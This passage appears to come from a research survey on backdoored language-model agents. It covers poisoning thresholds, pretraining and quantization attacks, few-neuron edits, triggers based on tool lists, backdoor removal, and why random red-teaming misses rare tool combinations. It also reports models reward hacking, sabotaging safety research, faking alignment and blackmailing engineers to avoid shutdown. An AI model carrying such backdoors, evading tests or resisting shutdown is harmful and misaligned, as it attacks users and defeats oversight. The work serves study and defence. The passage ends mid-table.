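Quantization could also leave signs a user might notice. In one comparison, the 4-bit version of a backdoored model made 1.8 calls on average for harmless requests that needed only one. The attack depends on the rounding method. It succeeded in 87% of trials with AWQ, which rounds each weight separately, but in none with GPTQ. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors, so the attacker's repairs at full precision change the rounded result.

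The model does not observe this condition, since nothing in its input indicates the precision of its weights. Users meet the condition whenever they load the model in a suitable low-precision format, which can take a single setting. Testers can meet it just as easily by testing the quantized version that users will run, but they would still need the right phrase or tool if the backdoor requires one. Many people also download copies that someone else has quantized. Pallakonda and colleagues note that whoever makes such a copy has the same opportunity to add a backdoor as the original publisher. Testing the publisher's file, even in every format, would not reveal a backdoor added to the copy.

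| Condition | What the model observes | Would an ordinary user meet it by chance? | Could a tester set it on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | A fixed string in the prompt | Almost never | Only by knowing or finding the string |
| Year | A date in the context | Yes, once the year arrives, if the context includes the date | Yes, by changing the date |
| News after the training cutoff | Unfamiliar events, or the topics of a particular year | Often, especially with web search | Yes for events that have happened, less reliably for future ones |
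| Input above a certain length | Relative positions of the tokens | Yes, in a long enough session | Yes, with a long enough input |
| Input of one exact length | Relative positions of the tokens | Rarely | Yes, but possibly only after trying many lengths |
| Weights at lower precision | Nothing, because the weights themselves differ | Yes, when running a quantized model | Yes, by testing the quantized version, with any phrase or tool it also needs |

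## How the hidden condition gets into a model and survives later training

Researchers put backdoors in most of the models described so far by fine-tuning them on examples made for that purpose. An attacker with less access can publish text that a developer later uses in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the web. Someone who can alter the finished weights can change a few neurons directly, without a training run.

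| Route | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Some of the fine-tuning data, or the whole process if the attacker publishes the model | Access to the original training |
| Pretraining | Public text that the developer collects | The training recipe, the later training and the weights |
| Weight editing | The weights, before the victim uses them | A full training run |

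### How much poisoned data fine-tuning takes

An attacker who can supply only part of the data needs to know whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the total matters. *SilentCall* tested this with its date-triggered backdoor by varying the two separately. The experimenters trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the payload appeared in at least 90% of triggered conversations.

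Success depended on the number of poisoned conversations, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 met the standard, even when they made up almost half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often met it, and adding clean conversations didn't prevent this.

Near the boundary, the result depended on the random seed. In one case, four runs that differed only in seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A model that uploads its user's credentials in 23% of triggered sessions is still dangerous, even though its backdoor counts as a failure here. The figure of 750 is therefore a threshold for a reliable backdoor, not a safe limit.

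The clean data kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 had a false-trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with only 7 of the 27 successful runs with more poisoned conversations than clean ones. Models trained mostly on poisoned data learned the payload but often produced it on earlier dates too, which would make them easier to catch.

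The result about numbers agrees with the 250-document finding mentioned earlier, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained 72 models of four sizes to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A likely reason is that training on clean text without the phrase does little to change how the model responds to it.

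Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack. But they always included as many refusals of harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples, so they couldn't have seen the loss of precision that appears when poisoned data dominates.

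The number of poisoned sessions needed varies. Boisvert and colleagues needed about 100 for their customer-service agent, while Syros and colleagues needed about 1,200 for high success on unfamiliar code. But Syros and colleagues kept their clean data fixed, so the number and share of poisoned sessions rose together. The amount needed probably depends on how complicated the payload is and how much the victim's tasks differ from the training tasks.

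### Why clean data can sharpen a trigger

Clean data can sometimes create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained German. The copy never answered in German, although a model can pick up tendencies from another copy of itself through such unrelated output. After they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

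The extra training time doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced it at most 4.0% of the time. The effect also appeared without hidden transfer between copies. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model to give Michael obsolete 19th-century bird names, it adopted a 19th-century persona with him in 8.1% of its replies. Adding examples in which other users asked for bird names and got ones still in use raised this to 71.9%.

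Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the name and the task, so the model can learn to link the unusual behaviour to either. It links the behaviour to the task because the task takes up much more of the prompt and learning that link requires a smaller change in the weights. The test questions mention Michael but have nothing to do with lists of numbers, so the behaviour doesn't appear. Adding clean examples of the same task leaves the name as the only reliable predictor of the behaviour.

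A simplified regression model expresses this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/N + c/(a + qB))

L is the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present without the training task. N and B are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c.

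With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, L stays at 0.06 however much clean data there is. In the experiments, unrelated instructions also produced no German, and getting German answers took about 500 poisoned lists. The formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

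The same reasoning explains the false triggers in *SilentCall*. A model trained with too little contrast learns to produce the payload on software tasks in general. The test conversations were also software tasks, so the payload appeared regardless of the date. In the German experiment, the same mistake made the behaviour disappear because the tests lacked the training task. Matched counterfactuals, such as those for CronList, are clean data with q close to 1.

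This is a problem for anyone who screens training data in batches. A developer could train a test model on a suspicious batch, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that batch with clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal which source an example came from, but they did not test this. In agent sessions, the tool list is one such feature, and a developer can't remove it because the agent needs the information it contains.

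### Poisoned text in pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether an outsider could backdoor an agent with web text alone. The experimenters pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model into a command-line agent using only clean data, first by fine-tuning on instructions and tool use, then by training on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script.

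They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of Unicode characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic employees' computers. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document: fake chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour, and ordinary documents, such as notes on a code change, that stated the rule as a fact.

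These results are for documents that stated the rule, after all three stages of clean training. A prompt counts as a success if the payload appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it would be in a single session. By itself, the 92.7% figure is compatible with an average success rate as low as about 8% per attempt. Even that rate would be serious in an agent that many people use every day.

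The test prompts may also explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The path was part of what the user was asking about, whereas the rare string was attached to an unrelated shell task, so the agent had to depart from its task to respond. The path trigger generalised well. After the first stage of clean training, the largest model responded to 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents. It had apparently learned to respond to the word in a path rather than to memorised paths.

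Fake transcripts worked much less well, succeeding 3.2% of the time for paths and 0% for the rare string in the largest model. The researchers suggest that clean chat training overwrites a learned pattern of replies but doesn't correct a stated "fact". If so, a filter for suspicious transcripts would miss the more effective documents.

Clean training did not remove the backdoor. The path trigger's success rate was low straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the agent's format. The developer's clean training then taught the model to use a shell, which also enabled it to carry out the payload. The success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of this training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

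Much smaller amounts of poison had a weak effect. With the rare string, the attack succeeded in one run of the largest model on 20.0% of prompts at the usual 0.1% poisoning rate, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest rate was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. A command that has to survive later training seems to need more poison, although Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining. All the agent models were trained on the same amount of text, so these results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grows.

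### Editing a few neurons

Weight editing suits an insider or someone who republishes a popular model in compressed form. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe Lazarus, a method that changes fewer than ten of the thousands of neurons in the model's last layer. They credit the core idea to Claude Code, which found it in February 2026.

Each neuron n has a gate, which sets its activity aₙ(h) based on a summary h of the context, and an output wₙ, which makes some next tokens more likely. The neuron adds the product aₙ(h)·wₙ to the model's running calculation. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. An attacker can therefore give them a new function with little harm to the model's abilities.

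Lazarus uses about one neuron for each token of the payload. The first neuron becomes active when the trigger is in the context and makes the payload's first token the most likely next token. The second becomes active when the context contains both the trigger and that first token, and so on. In other contexts, each neuron's activation aₙ(h) stays close to zero and the edit has almost no effect.

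| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Payload predicted when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The triggers were the ordinary strings "yml" and "django", which occurred in about half of the agents' recorded sessions. The payload never appeared in the untriggered tests. Zeng and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the preceding context alone to predict, better than chance, whether the trigger string would appear. The edited neurons may therefore respond partly to the kind of project, not only to the string.

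These success rates measure what the models predicted in recorded sessions, and the payload in the main tests only printed a harmless message. In a harder test, a single edit to the Qwen model had to make it produce a command in the format of whichever harness was running. This worked in 74.8% and 26.2% of sessions for the two harnesses whose formats were in the training data, and in 40.0% for a third whose format was not. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's harness would therefore have a less reliable backdoor. The edited Qwen models completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance.

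### Later training that never includes the trigger

Someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger might train the model further on good behaviour. Syros and colleagues did a version of this to restore their models' coding ability, which had dropped after they fine-tuned the string-triggered backdoor into them. They used a short period of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 ordinary coding tasks. The last two columns give average scores on two coding benchmarks.

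| Model | Attack success rate | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean | – | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| 4B, backdoored | 94.8% | 24.1% | 38.1% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| 9B, clean | – | 40.9% | 54.3% |
| 9B, backdoored | 84.1% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 36.5% | 47.3% |

The training restored most of the smaller model's coding ability but little of the larger one's, at least by these scores, and it left both backdoors intact. Reinforcement learning adjusts the actions a model tries during training. Without the trigger, the models did not try the payload, so there was nothing to penalise. The code-writing sleeper agents similarly kept their backdoor when trained on prompts that always gave the year as 2023.

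Tests that use 12 or 22 training steps chosen by an attacker are weak evidence of what a defender's longer training would do. The pretraining experiment is more informative because it used a full pipeline of clean training. However, Souly and colleagues found that at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much of a backdoor is left after clean training.

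### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested whether a defender can remove an unknown backdoor, A, by installing a second backdoor, B, with a known trigger and then training the model to behave normally when B's trigger appears. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The triggers were the location, network-address, language and formality conditions mentioned earlier, and the payloads included transferring money and deleting files.

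In 115 experiments, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* first recorded what installing B did to A:

| Outcome | What happens when A's trigger appears | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The model behaves normally | About 56% |
| Rerouted | The model carries out B's payload | 19 experiments |
| Partial | The model still sometimes carries out A's payload | 10 experiments |
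| Persistent | The model carries out A's payload as before | 15 experiments |

These figures don't quite agree. The last three rows add up to 44 experiments, or 38% of 115, so the share erased should be 62% rather than 56%. Either way, installing B left a trace of A in more than a third of the experiments.

The next step, unlearning B, was more effective. One version trained the model to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task. A's attack success rate was then below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Another version trained the model to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the malicious action, and A's rate was then below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The first version reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

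When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, backdoor A never survived unchanged. Installing backdoor B either erased A or made A's trigger produce B's payload, which the defender knows how to unlearn. This result may depend on how the experimenters built the backdoors. They had trained the models to write a set phrase on recognising a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. Installing B could therefore have affected A by changing what followed the shared phrase. An attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, so the result may not hold for real attacks.

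Models with two to four original backdoors were more resistant. Installing B erased only about 36% of the originals, although unlearning B then cleared 19 of 21. When the defender already knew one of the originals and unlearned it directly, the others also fell below 5% in 52 of 60 tests. Unlearning the network-address trigger had the least effect on the others.

The model may still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. In one cleaned model, the experimenters found signs of A's trigger in the intermediate layers even though the reply was normal. Later training might therefore bring the payload back, as happened with the sleeper agents trained on pirate speech. The experimenters could test A's trigger because they knew it, but a real owner would have no direct way to check whether the cleaning had worked, since the model would behave normally both before and after.

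### Which results carry over to tool lists

Nearly all of this evidence comes from other kinds of trigger:

| Finding | Triggers tested | Tested with a tool-list trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting clean examples keep a backdoor conditional | Dates, names, strings, tools | Partly |
| The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share | Dates, phrases | No |
| Poisoned web text can backdoor an agent | File paths, a rare string | No |
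| Editing a few neurons can install a backdoor | Phrases and ordinary strings | No |
| The backdoor survives later clean training | Strings, file paths, years | No |
| Unlearning a second backdoor usually removes the first | Locations, network addresses, language, style | No |

The first row is marked "partly" because the shell and CronList models were both trained with contrasting examples and behaved as intended, but neither team reported a version trained without them. Syros and colleagues also don't report reinforcement-learning results for the CronList version. *SilentCall* argues that any condition a model can read from its context could replace the date, which is plausible but untested.

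The results on survival may not apply well to backdoors triggered by common tools. Backdoors survived later training when that training didn't include the trigger, but almost any clean data for a coding agent includes a shell. Each session that begins with a shell and no payload trains the model against a backdoor like Haryati and Zychlinski's, so ordinary fine-tuning might weaken it. Reinforcement learning might not, because a payload that doesn't affect the task's score isn't penalized. The CronList backdoor should be more likely to survive both, since ordinary sessions are unlikely to contain its trigger string.

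Weight editing faces a different obstacle: the edited neurons are in the last layer, so information about the tool list, near the start of the context, has to reach that layer just before the model acts. Zeng and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could detect their string triggers in that layer with over 96% accuracy. Running the same test on contexts that differ only in whether a shell is available would show whether a tool-list trigger is feasible for this method.

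A defender could also choose a tool as the trigger for the second backdoor. If the result about triggers of the same type holds more widely, this would be the best choice against a hidden tool-list trigger. The simplest first experiment would be to install and unlearn a backdoor triggered by a harmless calculator tool, then check whether a shell tool still activates the original backdoor.

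## Tool-dependent misbehaviour that nobody planted

Backdoors tend to survive later training that never includes their trigger. Ordinary safety training can leave a similar gap, because much of it has consisted of conversations without tools. A model can then behave well in chat but badly as an agent, even though nobody chose a trigger or poisoned any data.

### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agentic tasks

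In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models trained with reinforcement learning in coding environments that had loopholes. The models learned to collect the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. This spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others is known as emergent misalignment.

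Anthropic's researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic ones. The 70% is a share of the earlier rate, so a model that had misbehaved in 20% of agentic trials would still do so in up to 14%. Agentic evaluations also differ from chat in their system prompts, goals and length, so the result doesn't show that the tools caused the difference.

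Jose and Stastny reproduced the first part of this in Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated.

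They also first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers to questions endorsed this view, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated values are therefore weak evidence of how later training will affect it.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the company's safety training did not stop Claude 4 models from sometimes blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether the training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, but concluded that the main problem was that nearly all of the harmlessness training had been chat without tool calls.

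One experiment added tool definitions to these chat exercises and varied the system prompts more, while keeping the users' requests the same. The tools were useless for the requests, but the model's behaviour in agentic tests improved somewhat faster. Because the system prompts changed too, it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

Another of their results complicates the explanation. Training only on conversations in which Claude advised a user about an ethical dilemma reduced misalignment in the agentic tests from 22% to about 1%. Chat training can evidently carry over to agents if it teaches the right thing. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports new failures in other simulated deployments, so good results on the original scenarios don't guarantee good behaviour in others.

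### Cues from the training data

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment could stay hidden until a prompt resembled the training data that caused it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly. In one condition, a system prompt also told the model to answer as a Python string, a format similar to the coding examples.

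| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1, with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the coding prompt, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The helpful answers hid the problem from a standard test but did not remove it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, clean examples similarly confined a behaviour to one user's name.

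A second experiment used recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned.

Further training on good behaviour worked better for Dubiński and colleagues than for Anthropic. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. With the coding prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The two studies used different models and training methods, so it is hard to say why so much more misalignment remained in Anthropic's. Dubiński and colleagues used only words or formats in a prompt as cues, and did not test whether offering a tool would have the same effect.

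### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

The best evidence that tools themselves matter comes from studies of harmful requests. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same requests under several conditions. In the most informative one, the model could see tools for carrying out the request, but the instructions asked it to reply in ordinary prose. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused:

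| Model | Chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, asked for prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
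| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Describing the models as agents made little consistent difference. Showing them the tools reduced refusals in all eight models and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall between the first column and the last. The models' internal activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but with tools available, a request had to register as more harmful before the models refused it.

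Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to identify refusals in the first two conditions but looked for specific tool calls in the other two. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes where possible. They can't say which stage of training created the gap.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, took the requests that each model had refused in chat and measured how often the model made an unsafe call for the matching request with tools. Across five models, the rate ranged from 9.8% for Command R 7B to 51.9% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low rate is weak evidence of safety, because it made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests with tools also named specific tools, so the results can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording.

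A model can even refuse a request and make a forbidden tool call in the same session. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models that were current in early 2026. When the system prompt stressed safety, the models made a forbidden call and then refused the request in their final reply in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made such a call in 79.3% of the runs that ended in a refusal, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the models may have looked at the data first and then refused, which is still harmful if looking was forbidden. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since had several successors, so these rates may no longer apply.

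Training models to refuse in text can sometimes reduce harmful tool calls too. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot that fine-tuned models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges. Harmful tool calls fell in three combinations of model and training method, and harmless behaviour stayed intact. In another model, Llama-3.2-3B, harmless tool use also fell, to 80.7%. Each result comes from a single training run.

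### Recognising a test from its surroundings

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The code-writing sleeper agents needed special training to tell "deployment" from "training" by the year, but a model that recognises tests can already make a similar distinction.

The clues that tell an agent it is in a simulation can be mundane. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that looked after a crew's life-support equipment in a simulation. Early versions of the simulation had equipment readings of zero, timestamps that counted up from zero and program files that an agent could open and read. After the researchers fixed these, the agents stopped describing their surroundings as a simulation in their reports, though they may still have recognised it as one without saying so.

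*Trilemma* (2026) tested groups of agents acting for different employees. A judge model flagged 140 of 350 agents for suspecting an evaluation. Another 38 noticed only that the environment was simulated, for example because the clock moved forward with each tool call. Most of those 38 used the same model, so sensitivity to a particular clue can vary between models.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated clues in the task that a session is a test from clues in the environment, such as suspiciously convenient tools and fake-looking tool results. They built an imitation of Claude Code and ran ordinary programming tasks in it. Asked to tell these sessions from real ones, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models were better at identifying sessions that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Since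 the software was the same, the task was probably the main clue.

In the sabotage scenarios, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 12.7% of the time without reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 26.5% of the time without reasoning and 36.3% with it. Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more such remarks than in previous models.

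None of these figures shows that recognition changed what a model did. Souly, Kirk and colleagues confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, so there was no difference in behaviour for recognition to explain. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that clear signs of recognition usually accompanied a refusal or a safe solution, but a suspicious request could cause both the recognition and the refusal. Recognition can also accompany worse behaviour. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a model took a broken part of its environment as evidence of an artificial test and, in its written reasoning, used this to justify actions outside its task.

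A better experiment directly changes whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes that model's system card on an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other measures. This is evidence that recognition affects behaviour, but Anthropic's alternative explanation is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the model would also do this with real users, and the suppression would have removed a useful safeguard.

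### Whether to call these backdoors

Under the broad definition in *BadNets*, the availability of tools and a situation that looks real can both be triggers. Tests done only in chat can miss tool-dependent misbehaviour whether or not somebody planted it, and a user harmed by it has little reason to care whether it was intended.

But the pattern is usually much less sharp than in a planted backdoor:

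| Behaviour | Condition | Rate with condition | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted payload in the 9-billion-parameter CronList model, string present | CronList in the tool list | 95.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B does not refuse a harmful request | Tools visible | 44.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B does not refuse a harmful request | Tools visible | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o gives a misaligned answer after training on 20% insecure code | Coding prompt | 22.3% | At most 0.4% |

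Attackers train with matched counterfactuals to get a sharp boundary between prompts that trigger the behaviour and prompts that don't. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce a sharp boundary, and the accidental one can fall in unexpected places. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to take on a sinister persona under a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In some versions of the model, the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona. Testers can't predict such a boundary by considering what an attacker would have chosen, because nobody chose it.

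The refusal gap also differs from a backdoor in that the user supplies the harmful aim. Tools make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whereas the shell-triggered model attacked a user who had asked for the capital of France. Emergent misalignment is closer to a backdoor in this respect, since the harmful aim can come from the model.

The training data may also contain nothing suspicious. In Anthropic's study, the cause was a set of coding tasks with loopholes. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) similarly found that rewarding task completion could make rule-breaking frequent even when the rules and the reward conflicted in only a minority of tasks. A developer checking for this cause would need to look for badly designed rewards rather than an attacker's examples. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial agent sessions remained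 misaligned even after the researchers had filtered out the harmful actions.

Dubiński and colleagues fairly describe their models' behaviour as "backdoor-like". Calling it simply a backdoor would suggest that somebody planted it and send investigators looking for a culprit. The form of the misbehaviour may help to distinguish a planted backdoor from accidental misalignment. The shell-triggered model issued the same memorised command whatever the user wanted, whereas an accidentally misaligned model is more likely to do different harmful things in different situations. This sign isn't conclusive, because an attacker can also train a general tendency, such as writing insecure code.

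## What behavioural red-teaming would find

Behavioural red-teaming means running a model in situations that might provoke bad behaviour and watching what it does. A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can find the backdoor this way only if a run happens to meet the trigger, the payload appears and someone notices it. Let p be the chance that a run meets the trigger, a the attack success rate, and d the chance that the tester notices a payload when there is one. A single run finds the backdoor with probability p·a·d, and k independent runs find it at least once with probability

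1 − (1 − p·a·d)^k

A tester can always pay for more runs, but they don't help if p or d is zero.

### How combinations of tools escape random testing

Suppose a harness has 40 tools and the tester offers the model 8 of them, drawn at random for each run. A run includes a particular tool with probability 8/40, a particular pair with probability 8/40 × 7/39, and a particular triple with probability 8/40 × 7/39 × 6/38.

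| Tools the trigger needs | Chance that one run offers them | Chance that 50 runs miss the backdoor (a = d = 1) | Chance that 50 runs miss it (a = 0.628, d = 0.5) | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it (a = d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | Under 0.01% | 4% | 14 |
| Two | 3.6% | 16% | 57% | 82 |
| Three | 0.57% | 75% | 91% | 528 |

The value 0.628 is the success rate of the smaller CronList model, and 0.5 is an arbitrary figure for a tester who misses half the payloads.

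Real tests will often do worse than this, because testers don't draw tools at random. They include shells and file readers in test after test, but may never include an obscure scheduling tool. The formula also assumes a new draw for every run. If the tester draws one list of tools and uses it 50 times, the chance of offering a given pair stays at 3.6%, and the repetition helps only if the payload doesn't always appear when the pair is present.

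A secret string makes the search much harder. Suppose the trigger needs one of the 40 tools and a word that the tester has to guess from 50,000 equally likely candidates, one per run. Then p falls from 20% to 0.0004%, and a 95% chance of detection takes about 750,000 runs. The tester could put thousands of candidate words into one file, which would help against ordinary words but not much against a made-up string, since there are far too many possible strings to list.

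If the trigger needs a tool outside the tester's pool, p is zero, and no number of runs will set off the backdoor. A tester can easily leave out such a tool. Syros and colleagues cut Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to a small subset to keep the tested agents lightweight and comparable. They could include CronList because they knew their backdoor needed it. An auditor who made the same cut for the same reasons would probably leave CronList out.

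### Applying the calculation to known attacks

No independent team has tried to find the published tool-list backdoors without knowing the trigger. Most of the judgements below are therefore inferences from the measured trigger conditions:

| Backdoor | What a run must include | Chat-only test | Agent test with a shell and logged calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell on the first turn | A shell | Misses it (measured) | Should find it within a few runs (inferred) |
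| CronList plus a string | CronList and the string | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it, apart from stray misfires (inferred) |
| Date in 2026 | A 2026 date and a shell | Probably misses it (inferred) | Finds it if the prompt gives a 2026 date (inferred) |
| File tools, then network tools in a later session | The string, lasting memory and the right order of tools | Misses it (inferred) | Misses it if each run starts with an empty memory (inferred) |

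Haryati and Zychlinski argue that people who download a model usually try it as a plain chatbot, where their shell-triggered model is benign. Their trials without any sign of a tool support this. With a shell in a familiar format, p and a are both close to 1, so the outcome depends on d. The tester has to look at the tool calls, because the command never appears in the replies. A lookup command before an answer about the capital of France should seem odd, although Haryati and Zychlinski point out that it resembles the small checks agents often make of their surroundings.

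The CronList backdoor should escape most tests, but the larger model might give itself away by misfiring. If the payload appears without the trigger at a rate f, the chance of finding it in one run becomes

[p·a + (1 − p)·f]·d

With p = 0, this is f·d. The larger model's false-trigger rate was 5.0% with CronList and no string, and 1.0% with neither. At those rates, a tester who ran 100 ordinary tasks and noticed every payload would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one misfire with CronList in the tool list and a 63% chance without it. These percentages are rough because the rates come from so few misfires. The smaller model never misfired, and more testing of this kind might reveal nothing.

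### What benchmarks miss

A benchmark can fail to find a backdoor even if it has thousands of questions, because the questions may all leave the trigger out. *SilentCall* tested whether four alignment and factuality benchmarks could separate its date-triggered models from models trained on the same conversations without the poisoned copies. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and XSTest includes harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs concern social bias. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, using the backdoored version that had only supervised fine-tuning:

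| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on clean data only | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
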